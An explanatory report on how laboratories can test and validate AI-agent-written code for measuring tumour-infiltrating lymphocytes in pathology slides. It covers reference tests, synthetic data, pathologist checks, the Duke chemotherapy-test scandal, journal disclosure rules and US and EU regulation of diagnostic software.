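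A program can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. Code that uses the wrong normalisation constants, or finds no cells at all, may still count the same number of cells before and after a rotation. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) examines when a set of relations is good enough. It uses mutants, copies of a program with deliberate errors, but covers only very small programs that return a single number. A laboratory can apply the same idea by adding likely errors one at a time, such as a wrong scale or a reversed outcome code, and confirming that at least one test fails for each.

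### Synthetic data and a slow second version

Researchers can test the program on an artificial image whose contents they know. A square of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels at 0.25 microns per pixel covers one square millimetre. If it represents stroma and contains 500 lymphocytes, the correct density is 500 per square millimetre. A result of 125 suggests that the program used the wrong scale, 0.5 microns per pixel. A result of about 550 suggests that it counts nuclei twice when they cross the edge between two tiles. With tiles 128 microns wide and nuclei 7 microns wide, roughly one nucleus in ten crosses an edge. The same error would inflate every density in the study by a similar percentage, and a pathologist looking at a single tile would see nothing wrong.

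The model that outlines nuclei may not recognize drawn circles as lymphocytes. The tester can instead paste real nuclei onto empty stroma, or skip the model and give the program a list of outlines. Skipping the model tests only the geometry, where the scale and edge errors arise.

A biostatistician can test the survival analysis code on simulated data. Each dataset would have 400 patients, some still alive at last contact, and a true hazard ratio of, say, 0.80 for each extra 1,000 lymphocytes per square millimetre. Over 1,000 such datasets, the code's 95% confidence interval should contain 0.80 about 950 times, and usually between 936 and 964 times, given random variation. If the code drops the patients who are still alive, its estimates will be biased and its intervals will tend to miss 0.80 more often.

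Synthetic data cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so the laboratory also needs a check on real slides. The Fred Hutch guide suggests writing a second version of the code that is very slow but obviously correct. For the lymphocyte density, a plain loop would go through the outlines one at a time and count each nucleus whose centre is in the stroma. Another would add up the stroma's pixels.

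This version might take hours per slide, but the laboratory needs to run it on only a few slides. Its results should match the fast pipeline's exactly if both start from the same outlines. It can expose errors that agents introduce when they speed up the code, such as losing a batch of tiles when several processors share the work. An independent rewrite by a second model can also find such errors, but a person can read 30 lines of simple code carefully enough to know they are right.

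### Overlays, pathologists' counts and a second cohort

The tests so far don't show whether the pipeline has identified the right cells in this study's tissue. A short script can draw a random sample from the full list of slides, with enough from each hospital, and save overlays of the nuclei and the border of the stroma. A pathologist then checks the outlines and labels. The team should agree in advance on what counts as a failed slide, and the pathologist should judge each slide before seeing its density.

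Pathologists' own scores provide another comparison, but they use a different unit. International guidelines define the score as the percentage of stromal area that lymphocytes occupy, according to *Assessment of Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*. The guidelines also exclude dead tissue and lymphocytes around precursor lesions, among other things. An agent that doesn't know these rules would probably include what they exclude.

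A rough conversion can still catch a large error in scale. A lymphocyte nucleus 7 microns wide covers about 38 square microns, so 1,220 of them per square millimetre cover nearly 5% of the stroma. If the pipeline reported 305, the nuclei would cover only about 1%. A pathologist who had scored many of these slides at 5% would have reason to question the scale. For a more exact comparison, pathologists can count individual cells in small regions, which gives a result in the same unit as the pipeline's.

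Ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for this comparison, because densities that are all four times too low correlate perfectly with the true ones. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also falls when two sets of measurements differ in level or spread:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. If the true densities have a standard deviation equal to their mean, dividing them all by four leaves ρ at 1 but lowers the CCC to 0.31.

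Pathologists don't agree perfectly with each other. In *Comprehensive evaluation of methods to assess overall and cell-specific immune infiltrates*, two experienced pathologists who scored stromal lymphocytes in breast cancer reached a CCC of 0.84. A pipeline that reaches about 0.8 against one pathologist may therefore be doing as well as a second pathologist would. Averaging several pathologists' scores helps, and *Comprehensive multiplexed immune profiling of the ductal carcinoma in situ immune microenvironment* compared measured densities with the average of two pathologists' scores. In the same study, one pathologist also scored every available slide from 20 women, which shows how much the score varies within a patient even when no program is used.

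Shared data could reduce this work. *Development of Training Materials for Pathologists to Provide Machine Learning Validation Data* describes a project to collect pathologists' annotations for testing programs that measure stromal lymphocytes. A laboratory would still need some counts on its own slides, since its scanner and stain may differ from those used for the shared data.

The last check is to test the model on an independent cohort from a third hospital. This can show whether the model relied on the original hospitals' scanners or treatment patterns. In the experiments from the NCI Imaging Data Commons, a classifier did well on test slides from the collection used for training but substantially worse on a second collection. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* gives a reason to expect such a drop even when the code is correct, so a drop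 doesn't prove there is a bug.

The cohort also needs enough deaths. If half the patients have high density, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is roughly 2/√d, where d is the number of deaths. With a true hazard ratio of 0.6 and 20 deaths, the estimate could easily fall between 0.25 and 1.44. With 80 deaths, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.93. The laboratory must also freeze the pipeline before opening the new data. If the agent revises the code after a disappointing result, the cohort has become training data and the laboratory needs a new cohort.

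### What 300 clean slides prove

If the pathologist opens 300 random overlays and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. If 1% of slides were wrong, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it even smaller. When no failures are found, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of slides checked, which gives 3% for 100 slides and 5% for 60. For 20 slides, the exact limit is 14%. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

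The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Three hundred tiles from three slides provide much less evidence than 300 independent tiles, because tiles from the same slide share tissue, stain and scan. The calculation also covers only errors that the pathologist can see. If the code uses the wrong scale for every slide, all 300 overlays still look right and the calculation gives an error rate below 1%, even though every density in the study is wrong.

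A coding error of this kind is in the program, so checking 300 slides from one pipeline tests only one sample of code. If an agent writes a new pipeline next month, the 300 clean slides don't show that it works, because it may mishandle every slide. To show by sampling that fewer than 1% of an agent's pipelines are faulty, someone would have to check 300 pipelines thoroughly and find them all correct. If they checked only ten and found them all correct, the faulty share could still be as high as 26%. Even these limits are optimistic, since pipelines from the same model tend to share mistakes.

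Every new version therefore needs its own test, even if the agent only fixed a small bug or updated a library. Systematic errors are easy to trigger. For example, a wrong scale affects every tile from that scanner, so one tile with a known density can expose it. The laboratory can run its reference, relation and synthetic tests automatically after each change, and reserve large samples of slides for occasional errors.

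### What experts do once and what they repeat

The table divides the experts' work between designing each check and using it in a new study.

| Check | When designing the test | In every study |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | Choose tiles, count cells, set tolerances | Nothing, unless the scanner, stain or model is new |
| Known relations | Decide which relations must hold | Nothing, unless the measurement changes |
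| Synthetic data | Define the tissue, patients and correct answers | Nothing, unless the statistical model changes |
| Slow second version | Read every line | Nothing, unless the measurement changes |
| Patient counts and split | Write the comparison | Confirm identifiers, outcome codes and expected numbers with the hospitals |
| Overlays | Define a failure | Inspect a new random sample |
| Pathologists' counts | Agree on the method and exclusions | Score some of the new slides |
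| Independent cohort | Decide what counts as success | Choose the cohort and interpret differences |

Designing the tests takes a lot of work at first, but later studies can reuse them. If experts need 60 hours to build the tests and another 8 hours per study, a single study takes 68 hours of expert time, while 20 studies average 11 hours each. The tests can also contain mistakes, especially when an agent helped write them, and Li and colleagues recommend that people review them as well as the code.

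For each study, a pathologist and a biostatistician have to answer three questions that stored tests can't: whether lymphocyte density is the right measurement for the medical question, which patients belong in the study, and whether there are enough deaths to support a conclusion.

### How much checking each use needs

For a first look at an idea, the invariants, the reference tests and about 20 overlays may be enough. Once written, the reference tests take almost no effort to run, and an expert can review the overlays quickly. The researcher should keep the result out of papers and grant applications until somebody has done more checks. Before colleagues build on the result, the laboratory should add the shuffled outcomes, the split check and a comparison with pathologists' counts.

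A published claim that density predicts survival needs all the checks, including the one in an independent cohort. If no suitable cohort exists, the paper can still report the association in these two hospitals, but it shouldn't imply that the association holds elsewhere. Using the result to guide treatment brings further legal requirements.

Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, offer a scale for describing how far a piece of work has got. It has five stages, and each requires all the earlier ones:

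- an illustrative output
- a demonstration that the workflow runs
- a computation that others can replay
- a scientific evaluation of the results
- a prospective test, in which new observations put the output to the test

An exploratory density map might stop at the second stage, while a published survival analysis should reach at least the fourth. Pham and Hy apply the scale to one use of a system at a time, so a good evaluation of lymphocyte density would not show that the same agent's HER2 measurements are reliable. They mapped 109 systems and found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than replayability and external validation.

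### What to record

Rerunning an analysis requires the exact code, the settings, the software versions, the model weights and a list of the input files. Saved intermediate results help people find where two runs diverge. The laboratory should also keep the prompts, the agent's model and version, its logs and a record of what each person checked. The code matters more than the prompts, because the same prompt can produce different code each time.

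The program should write its software and hardware details to a file while it runs, since plans and memory are unreliable. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), the specification written in advance estimated that one software library would be version 4.44 to 4.46, but the log recorded 4.49.0. No complete list of the software survived, and the log omitted the processor model. Even good records don't guarantee identical results. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) lists the details that existing checklists recommend and reports reproducibility problems in training large models even when those details are taken into account.

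### What journals require

Major medical journals allow AI-written analysis code if authors disclose it. ICMJE (2026), whose recommendations many medical journals use, added a section on AI in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper and to describe it in the cover letter and the appropriate part of the text. Humans remain responsible for the work, and journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances.

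The JAMA Network updated its rules in August 2026. According to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), authors may use AI to generate statistical code if they identify that code and name the tool, its version and its manufacturer. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the journals' position that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, with or without AI. For AI used in the study itself, Ball, on the AMA Style Insider blog, also lists the prompts, their order and revisions, the dates of use and the methods for dealing with inaccurate output among the details to report.

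Elsevier has the clearest rule on code. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* require authors who write or edit research code with AI to declare this in detail in the Methods section. Code written with AI must meet the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other code. Some journals ask for more, such as PJOHNS, whose *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires the full prompt behind AI-generated research results, the time and date of the query, and the tool's version.

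*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), an August summary, sorts uses of AI by risk. Recommending a statistical test falls in the middle tier, which requires human oversight, verification and disclosure. The policies forbid presenting an AI-generated analysis as a person's work. Cleaning data and removing duplicates fall in the lowest tier, which seems too lenient for a survival study. An agent that removes the wrong duplicates, or fails to detect that one patient has three rows, can change the result as much as a poor choice of test.

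These rules establish who is responsible and what authors must disclose, but they don't list the tests that analysis code has to pass. Reporting guidelines fill part of this gap. GAMER, from *Reporting guideline for the use of generative artificial intelligence*, has nine items, including the tool's specifications, the prompting techniques and how the authors verified the content. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) describes plans for a checklist for the code behind diagnostic and prognostic models.

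For the lymphocyte study, a useful Methods statement would name the agent and its version, link to the code and prompts, and state which parts the agent wrote. It would also report the results of the checks, for example that the pipeline matched all 50 reference tiles within the tolerance, that a pathologist found no failures in 300 random overlays, and that the average AUC over 100 shuffles was 0.50. Readers could then judge the evidence instead of relying on the authors' statement that they "reviewed" the code.

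Few authors have disclosed using AI. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. The journals required a declaration about AI, yet only 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%) disclosed any use, and 15 mentioned using it to write code. In earlier surveys, 28% to 76% of researchers said they had used AI in their work. Habits may have changed since 2024, but readers still can't assume that people wrote a paper's code just because the paper has no statement about AI use.

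## What more must be shown before the output is used in patient care?

Between 2007 and 2010, researchers at Duke University ran three clinical trials that used gene-expression tests to help choose cancer patients' chemotherapy. The tests were invalid, and the analysis behind them, though written by people, contained the same kinds of silent error that AI agents make.

### Shifted genes and reversed labels

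The Duke group published its method in 2006. The researchers took a standard panel of cancer cell lines, picked those most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. A model then used those genes to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond.

Investigators at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, so two biostatisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it. They had to infer many of the steps from the published data and figures (*Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, 2009).

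The gene list for the drug cisplatin had 45 entries. As printed, those genes did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one a row below it in the data table, 41 entries matched the output of the Duke group's own software. The other four were DNA-repair genes, which the paper had cited as a biological reason to believe the result. The software had selected none of these four, and the data the group used contained no measurements for two of them.

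The list for a second drug, pemetrexed, had the same shift, and its sensitive and resistant labels were reversed. With reversed labels, a more accurate model does more harm because it more reliably recommends the drug to patients who won't benefit. For a third drug, doxorubicin, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once labeled sensitive and three times labeled resistant. Duplicates and contradictory labels remained after the group published two corrections.

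Nothing in the published scores indicated a problem. In one validation study, the best predictor had a reported AUC of 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction had an AUC of 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

### How the tests reached patients

By July 2010 the trials had enrolled 127 patients with breast or lung cancer, according to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. The first trial to use the cisplatin test treated lung cancer, but the Duke group had tried the test on ovarian cancer samples and had reported no validation on lung tumours. The group had also not locked its models; for example, it used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours.

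Several expert reviews failed to stop the trials. Baggerly and Coombes first contacted the Duke group in November 2006. The Duke committee that reviewed trial protocols apparently relied on the journals' decisions to accept the papers. When Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, it asked two outside statisticians to assess the tests. Meanwhile, Baggerly reported that all the validation samples in newly posted data were mislabeled, but Duke's leaders did not pass his report to the statisticians because they feared it would bias them. The statisticians could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the results, yet they judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials.

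The National Cancer Institute obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test in 2010, could not reproduce the results, and asked for the raw data. Duke then compared the drug-sensitivity measurements it had supplied with the original records and found that they differed. The test's predictions had been significantly associated with the incorrect measurements, but the association disappeared completely when the correct ones were used. Duke ended all three trials.

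The case involved misconduct as well as honest error. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) records that Anil Potti, one of the two lead researchers, engaged in research misconduct. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) reports that he settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a five-year bar from federal health research funding.

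### What the 2012 report required

The Institute of Medicine committee set out the steps a test should pass before it guides treatment in a trial:

- Researchers define the test completely, including every computational step and its intended use, and then lock it.
- They confirm it on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes until the locked test has produced its results.
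- They make the data and code available so that others can check them.
- A certified clinical laboratory validates the locked test, after the researchers have discussed it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.
- Nobody changes the test during the trial without amending the protocol and talking to the FDA. A substantial change may mean starting the trial again.

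None of this depends on who wrote the code, so it can also apply to an agent's pipeline. An agent's program could introduce a row shift as easily as a spreadsheet could. An agent could also give a convincing biological explanation for a wrong list of genes, as the Duke paper did.

The case also shows that expert review depends on the information reviewers receive. Duke's outside statisticians lacked the information that would have changed their answer. The Institute of Medicine reports that Duke surveyed 162 investigators on 40 of Potti's papers, and that none had raised concerns before the university contacted them. A reviewer of an agent's pipeline therefore needs the original slides and hospital records as well as the agent's tables and summary. Locking the code would not have exposed the altered measurements either, so someone other than the developers should hold the outcome data.

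### Code written once and code written for each patient

An agent can help build a clinical test by writing a single program, which people then lock and validate, or by writing a new program for each patient.

In the first case, the laboratory can treat the program like any other. The process by which the agent wrote it may have been unpredictable, but once the whole pipeline is locked, a test on 200 patients is evidence about the same program that the laboratory will use on later patients.

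In the second case, those 200 patients' slides were analyzed by 200 different programs, and the next patient's will be analyzed by a new one. Ngo and colleagues warn that even identical requests can produce different outputs. Suppose an agent uses the wrong scale in 2% of the programs it writes. A laboratory that tests it on 50 slides with known densities has a 36% chance of seeing no error (0.98⁵⁰). Among the next 1,000 patients, about 20 will get a wrong density, and nobody will know which ones. If a locked program had the same error, a single slide with a known density could expose it.

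Pathologists don't repeat their reasoning exactly either, and laboratories still rely on them. A laboratory could likewise measure an agent's error rate over many cases, but that rate would be an average for one version of the agent and may no longer hold when the supplier updates the language model. The laboratory could also run stored reference tests on each new program before releasing a result. These would catch a wrong scale, but not a mistake that only the new program makes and no test covers.

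Routine measurements give little reason to take this risk, since every patient needs the same calculation. Ngo and colleagues advise using ordinary rule-based software where inputs are stable and rules are fixed, and keeping agents for unstructured or unpredictable work. For example, an agent could collect a patient's earlier reports and then call a locked program to calculate the density.

Even that arrangement needs its own validation. Ngo and colleagues recommend testing each component, then the whole system with contradictory records, interrupted tasks and deliberately broken tools. A silent trial follows, in which the system works on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. Statistical guarantees are also harder to obtain for an agent. Lu and colleagues explain that conformal prediction can limit a fixed predictor's error rate under certain assumptions, but that this guarantee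 does not extend to an agent's whole chain of decisions.

### Three kinds of validity

A locked program can work as intended and still be useless to patients. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes three questions that a developer must answer in order.

Analytical validity means that the test accurately and reliably measures what it is supposed to measure. For lymphocyte density, the laboratory would compare the program's results with pathologists' counts, rescan the same slides on different days and scanners, and find the smallest area of stroma that gives a stable result. Most of the technical checks for research code are tests of analytical validity.

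Clinical validity means the result reliably identifies or predicts the patient's condition. The evidence must come from patients like those who will receive the test, and the cut-off must be fixed in advance. Lu and colleagues cite a cervical screening program whose early versions had a near-perfect AUC in internal validation but failed on outside data.

The proportion of patients who have a condition affects how often a program's positive results are right, even when its sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere. Suppose a program detects microsatellite instability in 95% of the tumours that have it and correctly rules it out in 80% of the rest. If 15% of a hospital's patients have unstable tumours, 46% of the program's positive results are right. If only 5% do, 20% of its positive results are right.

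Clinical usefulness, which the committee calls clinical utility, means that patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't. A test can predict survival well and still fail this requirement. For example, if 90% of patients with dense lymphocytes and 70% of the others survive five years, whichever of two drugs they take, then lymphocyte density helps predict survival but doesn't help doctors choose between the drugs. To guide that choice, the test has to predict a difference in how well the drugs work.

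The committee considers a prospective randomised trial the ideal evidence of usefulness, but accepts that one is not always feasible and that stored specimens from earlier trials can sometimes be used instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in five-year survival from 80% to 85%, a prospective trial would need about 900 patients in each group. Using an agent to write the analysis code can save programming time, but the patients must still be followed for five years.

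### What the United States requires

The FDA's authority over medical devices extends to software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services oversees clinical laboratories under a law called CLIA. Which rules apply depends largely on whether a developer sells the program or a laboratory builds it for its own test.

A company that sells a lymphocyte-density program for treatment decisions is selling a medical device. The law exempts some decision-support software, but Ngo and colleagues point out that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The company must show the FDA that the program is safe and effective for its stated use, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Quality-system rules also require the company to control the design, validate the software and employ competent staff, but they don't forbid an AI agent from writing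 the code.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices concerns AI that runs inside the device. It would cover the network that outlines nuclei but not the line of code that divides cells by area, even if an AI agent wrote that line. The ordinary software rules would still apply to that code.

In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have brought most tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself under its device requirements. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule*, 2025), holding that such tests are not "devices" under the statute (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*). The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025), and the FDA restored the regulation's earlier wording on 19 September 2025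 (FDA, *Laboratory Developed Tests*).

The ruling does not clearly exempt the software inside such a test. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) argues that standalone or integrated software may still be subject to FDA regulation, depending on how the developer designs, describes and markets it. The regulatory position of a hospital that writes a density program for its own patients is therefore less certain than that of a company that sells one.

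In the Duke case, the university's ethics board believed that computational models were not devices, so the researchers never obtained the FDA exemption needed to test an unapproved device on patients. The Institute of Medicine committee thought an FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the validation problems. Since the 2025 ruling, a hospital can more easily argue that its own test needs no such review.

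CLIA still requires a laboratory to establish the accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and reportable range of any test it developed before reporting patients' results. These are measures of analytical validity. CLIA does not require proof of clinical validity or usefulness. It also requires qualified staff, including a laboratory director responsible for the quality of testing and a pathologist who signs each tissue diagnosis.

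Many laboratories also seek accreditation from the College of American Pathologists, which inspects them against its own checklists. The College's 2019 guideline on computer scoring of HER2, which covers a similar case, recommends that laboratories validate the system before clinical use and again after any significant change. It also recommends that the pathologist who completes the case check that the program analysed the right region. That check would miss a wrong normalisation constant, as would any visual inspection of the image.

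The rules may change further. CMS has asked for comments on AI-assisted interpretation of tissue slides, according to Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories*. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Build, buy, or borrow risk* describes a 2026 bill that would write analytical and clinical validity into law for laboratory tests.

### What the European Union requires

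The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (Regulation 2017/746) covers software that draws medical information from tissue samples. Software for diagnosing or staging cancer, or for selecting patients for a particular drug, generally falls into the second-highest risk class. An independent organisation (a "notified body") must assess it before sale. The manufacturer has to show that what the software measures is scientifically linked to the condition, that the software measures it correctly, and that the results hold in patients. The regulation does not generally require a trial showing that patients live longer. Each manufacturer must have access to a person with specified qualifications who is responsible for regulatory compliance.

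Hospitals can make and use their own tests under Article 5(5) without involving a notified body. They must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, work under a suitable quality system, document the test and review experience from its use. They may not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. From the end of 2030, under a 2024 amendment, they must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital could use an agent to write a density program for its own laboratory, but it couldn't use this exemption to pass the program to a hospital run by a different organisation.

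The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if a notified body must assess the device. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, build in automatic logging and show that the systems are accurate. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not cover AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

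The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lu and colleagues mention another 2025 proposal that could change which devices the high-risk rules cover, so a developer has to check the amended text before planning a launch.

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical-device software, sets out how developers should document requirements, design and test the software, control versions, manage risks and resolve reported problems. The work required increases with the harm a failure could cause, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury). Code that an agent produced in an undocumented session could fall into the standard's category for software without adequate development records. The standard does not cover the final validation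 of the device, so compliance is not evidence that a lymphocyte density predicts anything.

None of these rules bans AI-written code or requires a human programmer. They differ in what evidence they require and where a qualified person must take part.

| Rules | What somebody must show | Where a qualified person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use, or equivalence to a marketed device | Competent staff for design and testing |
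| CLIA | Analytical performance in the laboratory that runs the test | Laboratory director; pathologist who signs the diagnosis |
| College of American Pathologists guideline on HER2 | Validation before use and after significant changes | Pathologist who checks the analysed region |
| EU diagnostics regulation | Scientific validity, analytical and clinical performance | Person responsible for regulatory compliance, for manufacturers |
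| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, logging and accuracy | Trained people who oversee use |
| IEC 62304 | A documented process of development, testing and maintenance | No particular profession named |

No row requires a computational pathologist to read the code. A manufacturer could meet the requirement for competent staff with software engineers who know nothing about foundation models. But expertise matters. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians' ability to spot a model's reasoning errors correlated with their expertise at 0.917.

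### Changes after approval

The 2012 committee drew a "bright line" at the point where a validated test begins clinical evaluation. If the test is changed after that point, it must be validated again.

A strictly locked system can perform worse when a hospital's scanners, stains or patients change. Lu and colleagues describe a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in which a model that researchers updated when its data shifted did much better during the COVID-19 pandemic than a locked one. The study was not about pathology agents, and Lu and colleagues do not use it to argue for continual updates without controls.

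The FDA offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it will make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan might allow the manufacturer to add a scanner once the density matches reference values on a set number of slides. It would be hard to write a plan that lets an agent revise the code freely, because the manufacturer has to specify the changes beforehand.

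Laboratories that buy a program need their own controls. Bani recommends assembling a small local set of slides that vary in stain, thickness, scanner and damage, and running the program on them before first use and after every major change. For systems that include an agent, Ngo and colleagues recommend considering revalidation after any change to the language model, prompts, instructions, sources, connections or permissions.

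### Monitoring and responsibility for harm

Some problems appear without any planned change. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 tumours a month and normally classifies 30% of them as dense in lymphocytes. Chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 4.6 percentage points either way. If a scanner repair alters the colours and the share falls to 15%, the laboratory should notice within a month. If the share falls only to 27%, the laboratory would measure tumours from more than 900 patients, over about nine months, before it could tell the drop from chance.

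The alarm does not identify the cause. The share could also fall because a new screening programme brings in patients with earlier cancers, and the analysis software may then be working perfectly. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that recalibrating a model after mistaking one kind of shift for the other can make its probabilities worse. Rescanning the same glass slides every month would help tell the two apart.

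If a wrong density leads to the wrong treatment, Ngo and colleagues write that liability in the United States may extend to clinicians, hospitals, developers and vendors, depending on where the error arose and how people used the system. Lu and colleagues add that developers may be able to validate each tool separately, but responsibility for the combined workflow remains unresolved. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company would then have difficulty arguing that no one is at fault for a defect because an AI agent wrote the code.

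Requiring a pathologist to approve every result may not be enough. Ngo and colleagues call approval "theater" if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to challenge the result, and automation bias makes such approval more likely. For consequential decisions, they suggest making refusal the default, so the pathologist has to act to accept the result. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers approve.

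### How close pathology is

A small number of conventional AI products have reached the clinic. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in pathology-related areas by April 2026, of which seven analyse whole-slide images. Authorisation does not prove that a product will work well in a particular hospital. Bani reports that only a minority of marketed pathology products have external validation published in a peer-reviewed journal, and calls for each laboratory to verify performance locally before use.

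Agentic systems are further behind, and Lu and colleagues conclude that they have shown technical feasibility but not clinical benefit. Most of the prognostic systems they reviewed, agentic or not, relied on public data or past patients from a single institution, and nobody had tested any of them prospectively against a clinical endpoint fixed in advance. They also cite a review of 160 studies in which 41 had public code, and only 16 of those had an independent external evaluation.

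The largest prospective study they describe used agents to match 3,804 patients to clinical trials. The agents cut the median screening time from about 120 minutes to 30, including review by clinicians, but the study did not assess pathology diagnosis or measure any benefit to patients. Ngo and colleagues likewise expect the first uses in pathology to be outside diagnosis, and suggest starting with tasks such as retrieving a patient's history or watching for delayed cases.
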